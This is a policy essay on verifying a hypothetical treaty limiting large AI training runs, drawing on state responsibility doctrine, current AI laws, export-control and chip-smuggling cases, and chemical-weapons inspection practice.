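- **Direct responsibility.** "Each Party is responsible for every training run above 10^26 operations on its territory, including runs by companies. No such run may start without the Party's authorization and continuing supervision, notice to the other Party and outside testing."
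- **Sponsorship.** "Each Party shall ensure that companies on its territory start such runs only with its sponsorship, after notice and outside testing. A Party that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for a company's breach."
- **Duty to legislate.** "Neither Party shall carry out such a run without notice and outside testing. Before this treaty enters into force, each Party shall make it a crime for a company to do so, and shall give an agency the power to inspect data centres and stop runs. Each Party shall enforce this law."

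The table shows whether A would be in breach once X started its run without notice.

| | Direct responsibility | Sponsorship | Duty to legislate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ministry ordered the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Officials hinted and helped | Yes | Yes | Yes, for not enforcing its law |
| 3. Officials knew and did nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes, for not enforcing its law |
| 4. Officials did not know | Yes | Only if A's measures fell short | Only if A's law or enforcement fell short |
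| What B has to prove | The run, its size and the missing notice or tests | The same, plus a failure in A's measures | A missing law, or a run that A failed to act against |

Direct responsibility is the strongest answer to the deniability argument because A's statement that X is a private company would have no legal effect, and A would gain nothing by choosing not to know what X was doing. However, B would still need evidence of the run itself.

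A serious objection to making states directly responsible is that it could make an honest government less open. Suppose state A's regulator finds a training run that company X had hidden. Telling state B would mean admitting a breach, so A might quietly order X to stop instead, and B might never find out. The treaty could reduce this problem by treating A as compliant if it reported the run within, say, 72 hours of discovering it and also stopped it.

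Governments may also refuse to accept so much responsibility. They accepted it for space in 1967, when very few companies had anything in orbit, whereas AI developers are already rich and politically influential. But few companies can afford a 10^26 FLOP training run, so supervising them would be more like licensing rocket launches than policing factories.

The treaty would probably serve B best if it both made A directly responsible for its companies, with an exception for prompt disclosure, and listed the laws A must pass before the treaty takes effect. B could check the laws early and would not later have to prove what officials knew.

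All three versions cover only runs on the parties' own territory, so X could avoid them by renting chips in a third country. Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem for research, giving the example of a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The seabed rules address a similar problem by considering a company's nationality and who controls it. A and B would need to cover runs by companies that they control or that have their nationality, wherever the chips are.

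### Whether governments could keep such a promise

Under any of these models, A needs the legal power to make X comply. A finding that A broke the treaty helps B little once the AI model exists. To keep its promise in the invented treaty, A would need at least the power to learn of a large run before it starts, to have outsiders test the AI model, and to stop the run.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The larger developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois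 have adopted similar legal frameworks.

SB 53 produces useful information, but it would not be enough to implement the treaty. It does not require notice before a training run or give any official the power to stop one, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of a 10^26-operation run. California also cannot make treaties, and the federal government could not promise China that the state would keep its law.

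**The European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan computing well in advance, the notice can arrive before training ends, and perhaps before it begins. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict or recall them.

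The EU therefore comes closest to having the powers the invented treaty requires. But its main leverage is access to the European market, which matters less to a company that trains a model in Texas or Hangzhou and uses it only internally. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where B is likely to be most suspicious.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the US government the power to "block or deter" the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. These measures would come too late to enforce a treaty that restricts training, because a company can train a model and use it internally without releasing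 it.

By November, Amodei (2026) had gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he outlined would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would give A most of what it would need, since evaluators inside X would probably notice preparations for a huge training run, and the government could then forbid it. A treaty would have to add a duty to notify B.

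A legal power can still be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would require government testing before release. The testers could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the agency's staffing. The power to block training that Amodei proposes would also be weak if the agency had too few people to judge which runs were risky.

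Congress has not enacted Amodei's plan and may not do so. New AI legislation would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

In the meantime, the US government can hardly claim that it has no means of restraining a developer. In 2026, after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around two Anthropic models' safeguards, a government order in effect banned both models worldwide, according to the security site War on the Rocks. The whole episode took about a day. Anthropic said the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no specific details of the national security concern. But the order concerned finished models that officials already knew about, so it does not show that they could have found a secret training run. Nor does it show that an improvised order would survive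 in court for as long as a treaty lasts.

China could probably stop a known training run more easily, but its published rules are no better suited to a treaty on training, because its 2023 regulation on generative AI does not cover models that companies don't release.

Premise 1 of the deniability argument, that treaties bind states and not companies, is true but supports the argument much less than it seems to. Treaties on satellites, seabed mining and chemicals also bind only states, and states have still found ways to answer for private companies or to bind them through national law. The difficulty for AI is that neither the United States nor China has published a law that would let it honour a limit on training. B's negotiators should ask to see A's law before they rely on A's signature.

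## What export-control cases show about governments that disown a company

Even a government that has signed a treaty and passed the necessary law can claim it did not know what one of its companies was doing. Governments have made this claim for decades in disputes over export controls, which require companies to get official permission before sending sensitive goods abroad. Four cases, involving centrifuge parts, missile materials, milling machines and AI chips, are useful because leaks, court files or later events revealed some of what officials knew.

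### What "we did not know" can mean

When a government denies knowing about a company's sale, the truth may be any of three things:

- **It did not know.** Officials made reasonable checks and the company deceived them, or they had no reason to check.
- **It chose not to know.** Officials had a warning or an obvious reason to check, but they did not look, or they accepted the company's word because it suited them.
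- **It knew.** Officials with the power to intervene were aware of the sale, whether or not they had ordered it.

In the Firm X example, officials knew about the training run in variants 1 to 3. Variant 4 covers officials who did not know about it, including those who chose not to know.

### The ring magnets that China sold to Pakistan

In February 1996 The Washington Times disclosed American intelligence reports that the China National Nuclear Corporation had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written that September, describes three shipments to the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta between December 1994 and mid-1995, worth about $70,000 in total. Intelligence experts believed that the laboratory wanted the magnets for bearings in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

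International nuclear inspectors had no access to Kahuta. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty bars members from supplying specialized nuclear equipment to countries like Pakistan unless inspectors can check the nuclear material involved. But the magnets were not on the list of controlled items suppliers used to apply this rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* points out that manufacturers also put such magnets in stereos and windscreen wipers.

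The seller had been China's nuclear industry ministry until 1988, and in 1996 it was under the direct control of the State Council, the cabinet headed by Premier Li Peng. Even so, Chinese officials distanced themselves from the sale. A vice foreign minister did not deny it but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". In the negotiations that followed, Chinese officials would neither confirm nor deny it, and said any such deal would have been a routine commercial transaction, unlikely to interest senior leaders.

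American officials disagreed about whether to believe this. According to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, CIA Director John Deutch told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the trade representative's office objected that there was no solid proof. Those agencies also had an interest in trade with China. Boeing and Westinghouse had told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business there.

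American law required sanctions if Secretary of State Warren Christopher determined that China had "willfully" helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose them, because Christopher had concluded that a Chinese government-owned company had sold the magnets but that there was no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew.

This test was more lenient than the one in international law. If a mid-level official had approved the sale in an official capacity, the approval would have been China's act, whether or not Li Peng had heard of it. Christopher did not need to settle that, because he was applying an American sanctions law. A finding against Beijing would have cost American exporters far more than $70,000, and the result suggests that the accusing government may also prefer not to know, a possibility the deniability argument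 leaves out.

In return, China's foreign ministry announced a new pledge on 11 May that China would not assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. American officials said that Chinese negotiators had also promised not to sell ring magnets, but the public statement did not mention them. The agreement had no enforcement procedures.

The pledge came into question within five months. On 9 October The Washington Times reported on a CIA document about a second sale. The corporation's trading arm had reportedly sold a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment for a Pakistani nuclear facility that was also closed to inspectors. High-temperature furnaces can be used to shape uranium or plutonium. CIA analysts thought the sale had probably needed senior officials' approval, and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the equipment's destination. The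 State Department replied that it had not concluded that China had broken its May pledge. It did not say whether the sale came before or after the pledge.

If the CIA was right about the furnace, at least some senior officials knew about it. The excuse that had worked for the magnets was also much weaker by then. After four months of negotiation over a $70,000 order, Chinese leaders could hardly claim that the same corporation's sales were too small for them to notice.

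### Li Fangwei and Iran's missile programme

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, was a private trader with no known official position. He controlled a network of companies in eastern China, the best known of which was LIMMT. American prosecutors alleged that his companies sold metals and components to Iran despite a United Nations ban on their transfer there (Iran Watch, *Verified Complaint and Superseding Indictment Against Li Fangwei*, 2014).

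The United States pursued Li for more than a decade. It first put LIMMT on a sanctions list in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). American officials began urging Beijing to act against Li in 2006, but he and his associates were still doing business in New York in 2011, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran’s Chinese Missile Man*, which cites an indictment. Between those two dates, the Manhattan district attorney brought a 118-count indictment against Li and LIMMT, which the Criminal Law Library Blog reproduces.

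Federal prosecutors brought new charges against Li in April 2014, accusing him of moving millions of dollars through American banks in violation of sanctions. The U.S. government seized nearly $7 million from his front companies, the Associated Press (2014) reported, and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Li has never stood trial on these charges, and China does not extradite its own citizens.

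Beijing did not claim to be unaware of Li. According to Reuters (2014), foreign ministry spokesman Qin Gang urged the United States to stop sanctioning Chinese companies and individuals, and said that China would "seriously deal" with violations of its own laws.

There is little sign that the Chinese government dealt with Li. Liu (2018) found in *Karl Lee, where is he now?* that Li was still active in China and that he, his family and his associates were still exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to Iran. Liu, a research assistant at King's College London, used Chinese court records, company registers, online advertisements and trade data. If a researcher in London could find Li's companies in public records, Chinese investigators could have found them too.

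After 2006, then, Beijing either knew what Li was doing or chose not to find out. Neither would make his sales China's own acts without evidence that an official instructed or controlled them, and nobody has published any. A complaint that China failed to exercise due diligence would be much stronger, because in December 2006 the Security Council, with China voting in favor, required every state to prevent its nationals from supplying Iran with certain nuclear and missile goods.

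Li's case is part of a wider change. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (updated May 2026) cites official American sources as saying that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in transfers of nuclear and missile items. Companies and individuals in China continue to export related goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea. In 2022 the United States raised missile-related cases with Beijing, most of which were still unresolved a year later. In April 2026 the State Department called "entities in China" Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment.

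Beijing may have sincerely withdrawn from the trade and had trouble controlling thousands of small exporters, or it may be content to let private traders do what it no longer wants to do itself. The public evidence fits both explanations. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, thought the difference eventually stops mattering. He said in 2017 that even if the state did not sponsor the transfers, it had not devoted the effort needed to stop them, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice".

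### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee in Paris called CoCom. It had no treaty and no inspectors. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each government licensed its own companies' exports.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut along nine axes, which made them suitable for shaping smooth, quiet submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

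CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the companies lied to their governments. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model, which it could sell legally. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for the simpler model too. The two applications were consistent, and officials in both countries seem to have relied on the paperwork without examining the equipment. At this stage, probably neither government knew that the sale broke the rules.

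That changed in Japan at the end of 1985, when Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom with details of the sale. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and they chose to believe the company for more than a year, even as American officials kept pressing with more evidence. The case became public in March 1987, and Japanese police searched the company's offices the following month.

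Once the story was out, the punishment was quick. MITI banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned. A Tokyo court gave two employees suspended prison sentences in 1988 and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000. It was too late to prosecute the main sale, so the convictions concerned later shipments of parts and software. Japan also increased the penalties for illegal exports. Norway prosecuted a Kongsberg employee, tightened its controls and closed the trading subsidiary that had handled the deal.

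Quieter Soviet submarines threatened both governments too, so they had their own reasons to be angry. But Kumagai's letter alone had not led Japan to act, and the main change by mid-1987 was that doing nothing now risked American trade penalties. On 30 June the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg. The next day, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Japan relied on the United States for its defence and as a market for a large share of its exports, and the two countries were already in a trade dispute over computer chips. In 1988 the United States passed a narrower law that, for three years, banned imports from the two companies directly responsible and most federal purchases from their parent companies.

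Norway's ownership of Kongsberg made surprisingly little difference. There is no sign that Norwegian ministers directed the sale, and the United States sanctioned the companies rather than Norway.

### Nvidia chips smuggled into China

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before exporting its most advanced AI chips to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

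The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two calculations. One started from reports of chips missing from legal supply chains, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other estimated how many sellers operated in China's grey market and how many chips each sold. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be from 10% to 80%. An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The two studies roughly agree on that year, but their agreement is only partly independent confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

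Six training runs of the size that State A and State B prohibited could run simultaneously on 660,000 H100s, each taking about a month, but the actual chips are of several types and scattered among many owners.

**Operation Gatekeeper.** In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling AI chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips at $160 million or more and reports that over $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. In a related scheme, prosecutors allege, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a fake brand, "SANDKYAN". One of the accused ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China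 its H200 chip, one of the two models in the Houston case, as The Wire China (2026) noted.

**The Super Micro case.** In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, over a much larger scheme. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

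Three defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to deceive inspectors. Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That December, the night before a US Commerce Department inspection was due, cameras filmed people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October that one defendant, the contractor Willy Sun, had pleaded guilty to four counts. Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

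If the allegations are true, only part of Super Micro knew about the scheme, because a board member was running it while the compliance staff were being deceived. The Commerce Department had at least tried to find out what was happening.

Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers reached China. American authorities have arrested the owner of a California company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In November the Commerce Department announced that most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would also need a licence for advanced chips.

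### What Nvidia, Washington and Beijing knew about the chips

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

Senators asked Huang many questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Both companies deny wrongdoing.

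Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no-sell" list until June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Both statements can be true if he did not take the investigation seriously at first, but that would itself need explaining. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told him she could not tell whether it was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

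The hearing also concerned what American officials knew. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the chairman, Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it", and that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Since a federal investigation was under way in 2024, some officials evidently had suspicions well before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It is not yet clear who they were or what they could have proved.

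China's government has mostly dismissed the subject. On 12 November a reporter asked about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which had reportedly bought Nvidia H200 chips despite American controls. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned" (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). The university belongs to China's industry ministry, so other officials could easily have found out whether it had bought the chips. Beijing has also called American claims of Chinese spying related to Nvidia groundless and a pretext for a technological "blockade" (AFP, *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'*, 2026).

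Chinese officials must know about the trade in general. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade statistics often disagree, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but whoever was hiding the shipments seems to have hidden them from Malaysia and not from China. Beijing can also restrict chip imports when it wants to, as it did with the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington again allowed its sale in July 2025.

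None of this makes China responsible for a breach, because it never promised to enforce American export controls, and selling the chips inside China is legal. But if a future AI treaty required both sides to declare their chips, what Chinese officials know about smuggling would matter a great deal, because a declaration based only on legal purchases could leave out about a third of China's computing.

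### What made governments act

Better evidence did not reliably lead to action. The CIA's assessment of the magnets led to a pledge but no sanctions, and Kumagai's accurate letter led to a brief inquiry. Action seems to have depended more on what the denying government stood to lose and what the accusing government was willing to give up.

Japan stood to lose access to its largest export market. China lost very little by leaving Li alone, because American sanctions fell on his companies and not on Beijing. But China responded when it had something to gain. American law made a 1985 civil nuclear cooperation agreement conditional on Chinese progress in non-proliferation. China changed its nuclear export policy in 1997, and in January 1998 President Clinton told Congress that it had made substantial strides. The prospect of this agreement probably contributed to the change, although China had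 other reasons to improve its reputation.

Publicity also mattered because it made it harder for the accusing government to drop the matter. The ring magnet and milling machine sales became political crises only after newspapers reported them. Huang made his admission during a public scandal, after years of press reports about smuggling.

These cases suggest that the treaty between A and B could be improved simply by letting B send A a formal notice naming a company and a site, and requiring A to investigate by a deadline and share what it found. After that date, A could no longer claim to be unaware of the suspicion. The treaty should also require A to examine the site itself, because in 1986 MITI made the mistake of only asking the company. These terms would not have forced Beijing to arrest Li, but they would have made it much clearer whether its inaction was a choice.

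B may still decide not to send the notice if it wants A's trade or has a firm like Firm X of its own.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference is that exported goods have to cross a border. A shipment passes through at least two customs services and usually several companies, each of which keeps records. Those records can be false, but investigators can compare them, as Epoch AI did with the Malaysian and Chinese figures. The goods may also turn up somewhere else. A training run can take place entirely inside one country, on chips the company bought legally years earlier, and produce a model that never leaves the building. No customs officer sees it, and there may be no foreign buyer or shipping agent who could disclose it.

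A company can train its model on chips in another country, with only data crossing the border. Scott complained at the hearing that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to Epoch AI, American export controls generally permit this, with some restrictions on users and uses. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this computing.

Export controls also start with an application. Toshiba Machine lied on its form, but investigators could later compare the form with the machines in Leningrad. Neither the United States nor China requires a licence to begin a large training run, so Firm X could start one without filing anything for investigators to check later.

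The incentives are also different. When a company sells sensitive technology abroad, the buyer gets the technology and the seller's country gets some money. Japan did not want quieter Soviet submarines, and China gained only $70,000 from the magnets, apart from whatever it valued in helping Pakistan. After a forbidden training run, the model stays in A, where A's economy and perhaps its army can use it. A would therefore have a stronger reason to protect X than Japan had to protect Toshiba Machine, and the threat of losing a market might not change its mind.

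A denial would be harder to believe for AI in one respect, because the sums are much larger. Chinese officials could plausibly call $70,000 of magnets too small to interest their leaders. The 100,000 H100s in the Firm X example would cost more than $2 billion to buy and probably over $100 million to rent for a month, so A could hardly call the expense minor. The cost will fall, though, as chips improve and a run of the same size needs fewer of them.

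## How inspectors get into private facilities

A training run leaves no customs records, so B may need to send someone into Firm X's data centre to find out how the chips there have been used. X owns the building and never signed the treaty. Chemical companies never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention either, but international inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections under it in 2025.

Inspectors get in because governments promised them access and passed laws that make companies grant it. Companies tolerate this partly because inspections follow agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance, an arrangement called managed access.

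### How a chemical plant inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows peaceful uses of toxic chemicals and sorts those of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities. The convention also covers thousands of plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

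The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) tells British plant managers what to expect:

1. **The company reports to its own government.** British companies report to a small national authority, whose work the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes. An ordinary organic chemicals plant becomes open to inspection once it makes more than 200 tonnes a year. For one Schedule 2 chemical, the incapacitating agent BZ, the threshold is 10 kilograms.
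2. **The government reports to the OPCW.** Each state must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) notes.
3. **The OPCW chooses a site.** Its software considers how risky the plant looks and when inspectors last went there. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 or ordinary one.
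4. **Inspectors visit.** Usually two to four come, with government escorts. They tour the plant, then compare the declaration with production logs, invoices and stock records. At plants with scheduled chemicals they also do a mass balance, checking that what came in matches what the plant used, sold, stored or lost.
5. **Inspectors write a report.** The company and the government see a draft on site and can correct mistakes or ask inspectors to take out business secrets. Escorts check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives before they leave. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

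During the visit, the company may cover equipment, log off computers, put away unrelated papers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. It can also offer "random selective access", letting inspectors pick a building or a filing cabinet instead of seeing all of them. The guide advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious, and the company still has to show that it is complying.

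If inspectors see too little to reach a conclusion, they can record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member that the state may be breaking the convention. In Britain, the company may also face prosecution. A similar rule would give X a strong reason to cooperate and A a strong reason to make sure that it did.

### What inspectors cover and what they miss

The OPCW (2025) reports that 5,072 of the 5,502 declarable industrial facilities were open to inspection at the end of 2024. Its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that inspectors made 4,891 industry visits between 1997 and August 2025.

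In 2024, OPCW inspectors went to 39% of the Schedule 1 facilities and 18% of the Schedule 2 plants open to inspection, but only 3% of the rest. If they visited the ordinary plants in turn at the 2024 pace, they would inspect each one about once every 34 years.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year, and it has not yet returned to that level. The OPCW (2025) budget allows for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. But the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned in March that the 2026 plan might not be feasible, because of insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

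Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in the 200 inspections in 2024. They found 11 issues that needed further attention, and in 108 cases recommended adding information to the declaration. They took and analysed samples in only six inspections. These results could mean that nearly all declared plants obey the rules, or that a one-day visit with five days' notice mostly finds paperwork errors.

An AI inspectorate would have far fewer sites to cover than the OPCW, because few data centres are large enough for the Firm X run. With a staff the size of the OPCW's, it could probably visit each of them several times a year. Firm X could split the run among smaller sites, though, which would give inspectors more sites to visit.

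Undeclared sites are the bigger problem. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified that Syria had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but could never confirm that the declaration was complete. After the Assad government fell, the OPCW learned that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. In August 2025 former weapons experts told it about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the visit, and when inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026 the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been taken from the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard.

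### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, with 12 hours' notice. The other state cannot refuse, but the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request by a three-quarters vote.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, when the OPCW described the procedure. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW during much of the Syrian war, said that reports of attacks in Syria should normally have led to one, "but no member country was willing to do it".

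A government that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has to accuse another government publicly, may have to reveal how it got its information, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. If country B suspected country A, it would face all three problems and might also not want to risk its trade with A. The inspection can also be slow. Although the host may get only 12 hours' notice that inspectors are coming, it can take up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter.

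B would do better with a yearly quota of short-notice visits that it could use without giving a reason. The 2010 New START treaty gave the United States and Russia up to 18 such inspections a year at each other's nuclear bases. A quota would cover only the places the treaty listed, so B would still want a challenge procedure for the others.

### How American law limits inspectors

U.S. membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention does not by itself oblige an American company to admit OPCW inspectors. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government must first ask the owner, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. The U.S. Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches, so Congress had little choice but to require one.

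A judge must promptly issue a warrant for a routine inspection if the government swears that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. The government doesn't have to suspect the company of anything. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

Congress added several other limits:

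- Inspectors may not send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad.
- They may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, among other kinds, unless the convention requires it.
- Warrants can cover no more than 20 routine inspections a year of Schedule 3 and ordinary plants. The convention itself contains the same cap.
- The president may reject an individual inspector, even as a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing the decision.
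- The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security.

The president's power to refuse an inspection is very hard to reconcile with the convention. Britain's guide for companies says that member states cannot refuse an OPCW inspection. No president is publicly known to have used the power, but any other government that wants an exception could cite it as a precedent.

### The same limits in an AI treaty

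If A copied these provisions into its AI law, warrants for routine visits would cause B little trouble, because A's officials could easily swear that a large declared data centre was subject to inspection.

Requiring a warrant based on suspicion would be a serious obstacle. B's only evidence might be electricity figures and a surprising jump in the abilities of X's product, and a judge could reasonably find that this was not probable cause. A criminal warrant also requires a suspected crime. If A had never made it an offence to start a large run without notice, evidence of such a run would not justify the search, which is another reason for B to insist on seeing A's law first.

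The rule on samples matters less than it seems. An equivalent rule for AI would stop inspectors from taking copies of models or computer logs out of A, but X would demand that restriction anyway. Outside evaluators could test the model inside A, although B would lose the independent check that a foreign laboratory provides.

The exclusion of research data matters little when inspecting a chemical plant, but it would ruin an AI agreement because the records of a training run are research data. The exception for whatever the treaty requires would let inspectors see those records only if the treaty named them.

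If A's president refused an inspection, B would learn nothing about the run. But the refusal would be an official act of A, so A could not blame it on X. Unless the treaty allowed refusals, A would be in breach whether or not X had done anything wrong. B's negotiators should therefore accept warrants and focus on removing or narrowing the president's power to refuse.

### Biopreparat and the visits to Pfizer

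Biological weapons show what happens without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them, but has no compulsory declarations and no inspectorate.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that belonged on paper to the civilian microbiology industry. Its institutes employed tens of thousands of people and made vaccines and medicines, but they also developed weapons with money and instructions from the defence ministry. The military's control would have made this an easy case under the rules of attribution, but foreign governments could not see it. They learned the extent of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, and from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved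 to the United States in 1992. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, cite the case as a failure of relying on governments to report on themselves.

Pasechnik's information led British and American experts to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts hid what they could. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, a laboratory worker told David Kelly, a British microbiologist, that the staff worked with smallpox. Managers quickly denied it, since the Soviet Union's only officially approved stocks of the virus were in Moscow. The remark revealed more than most of the tour did. Inspectors would lose this kind of evidence under a treaty that let them see X's servers but not talk to its engineers.

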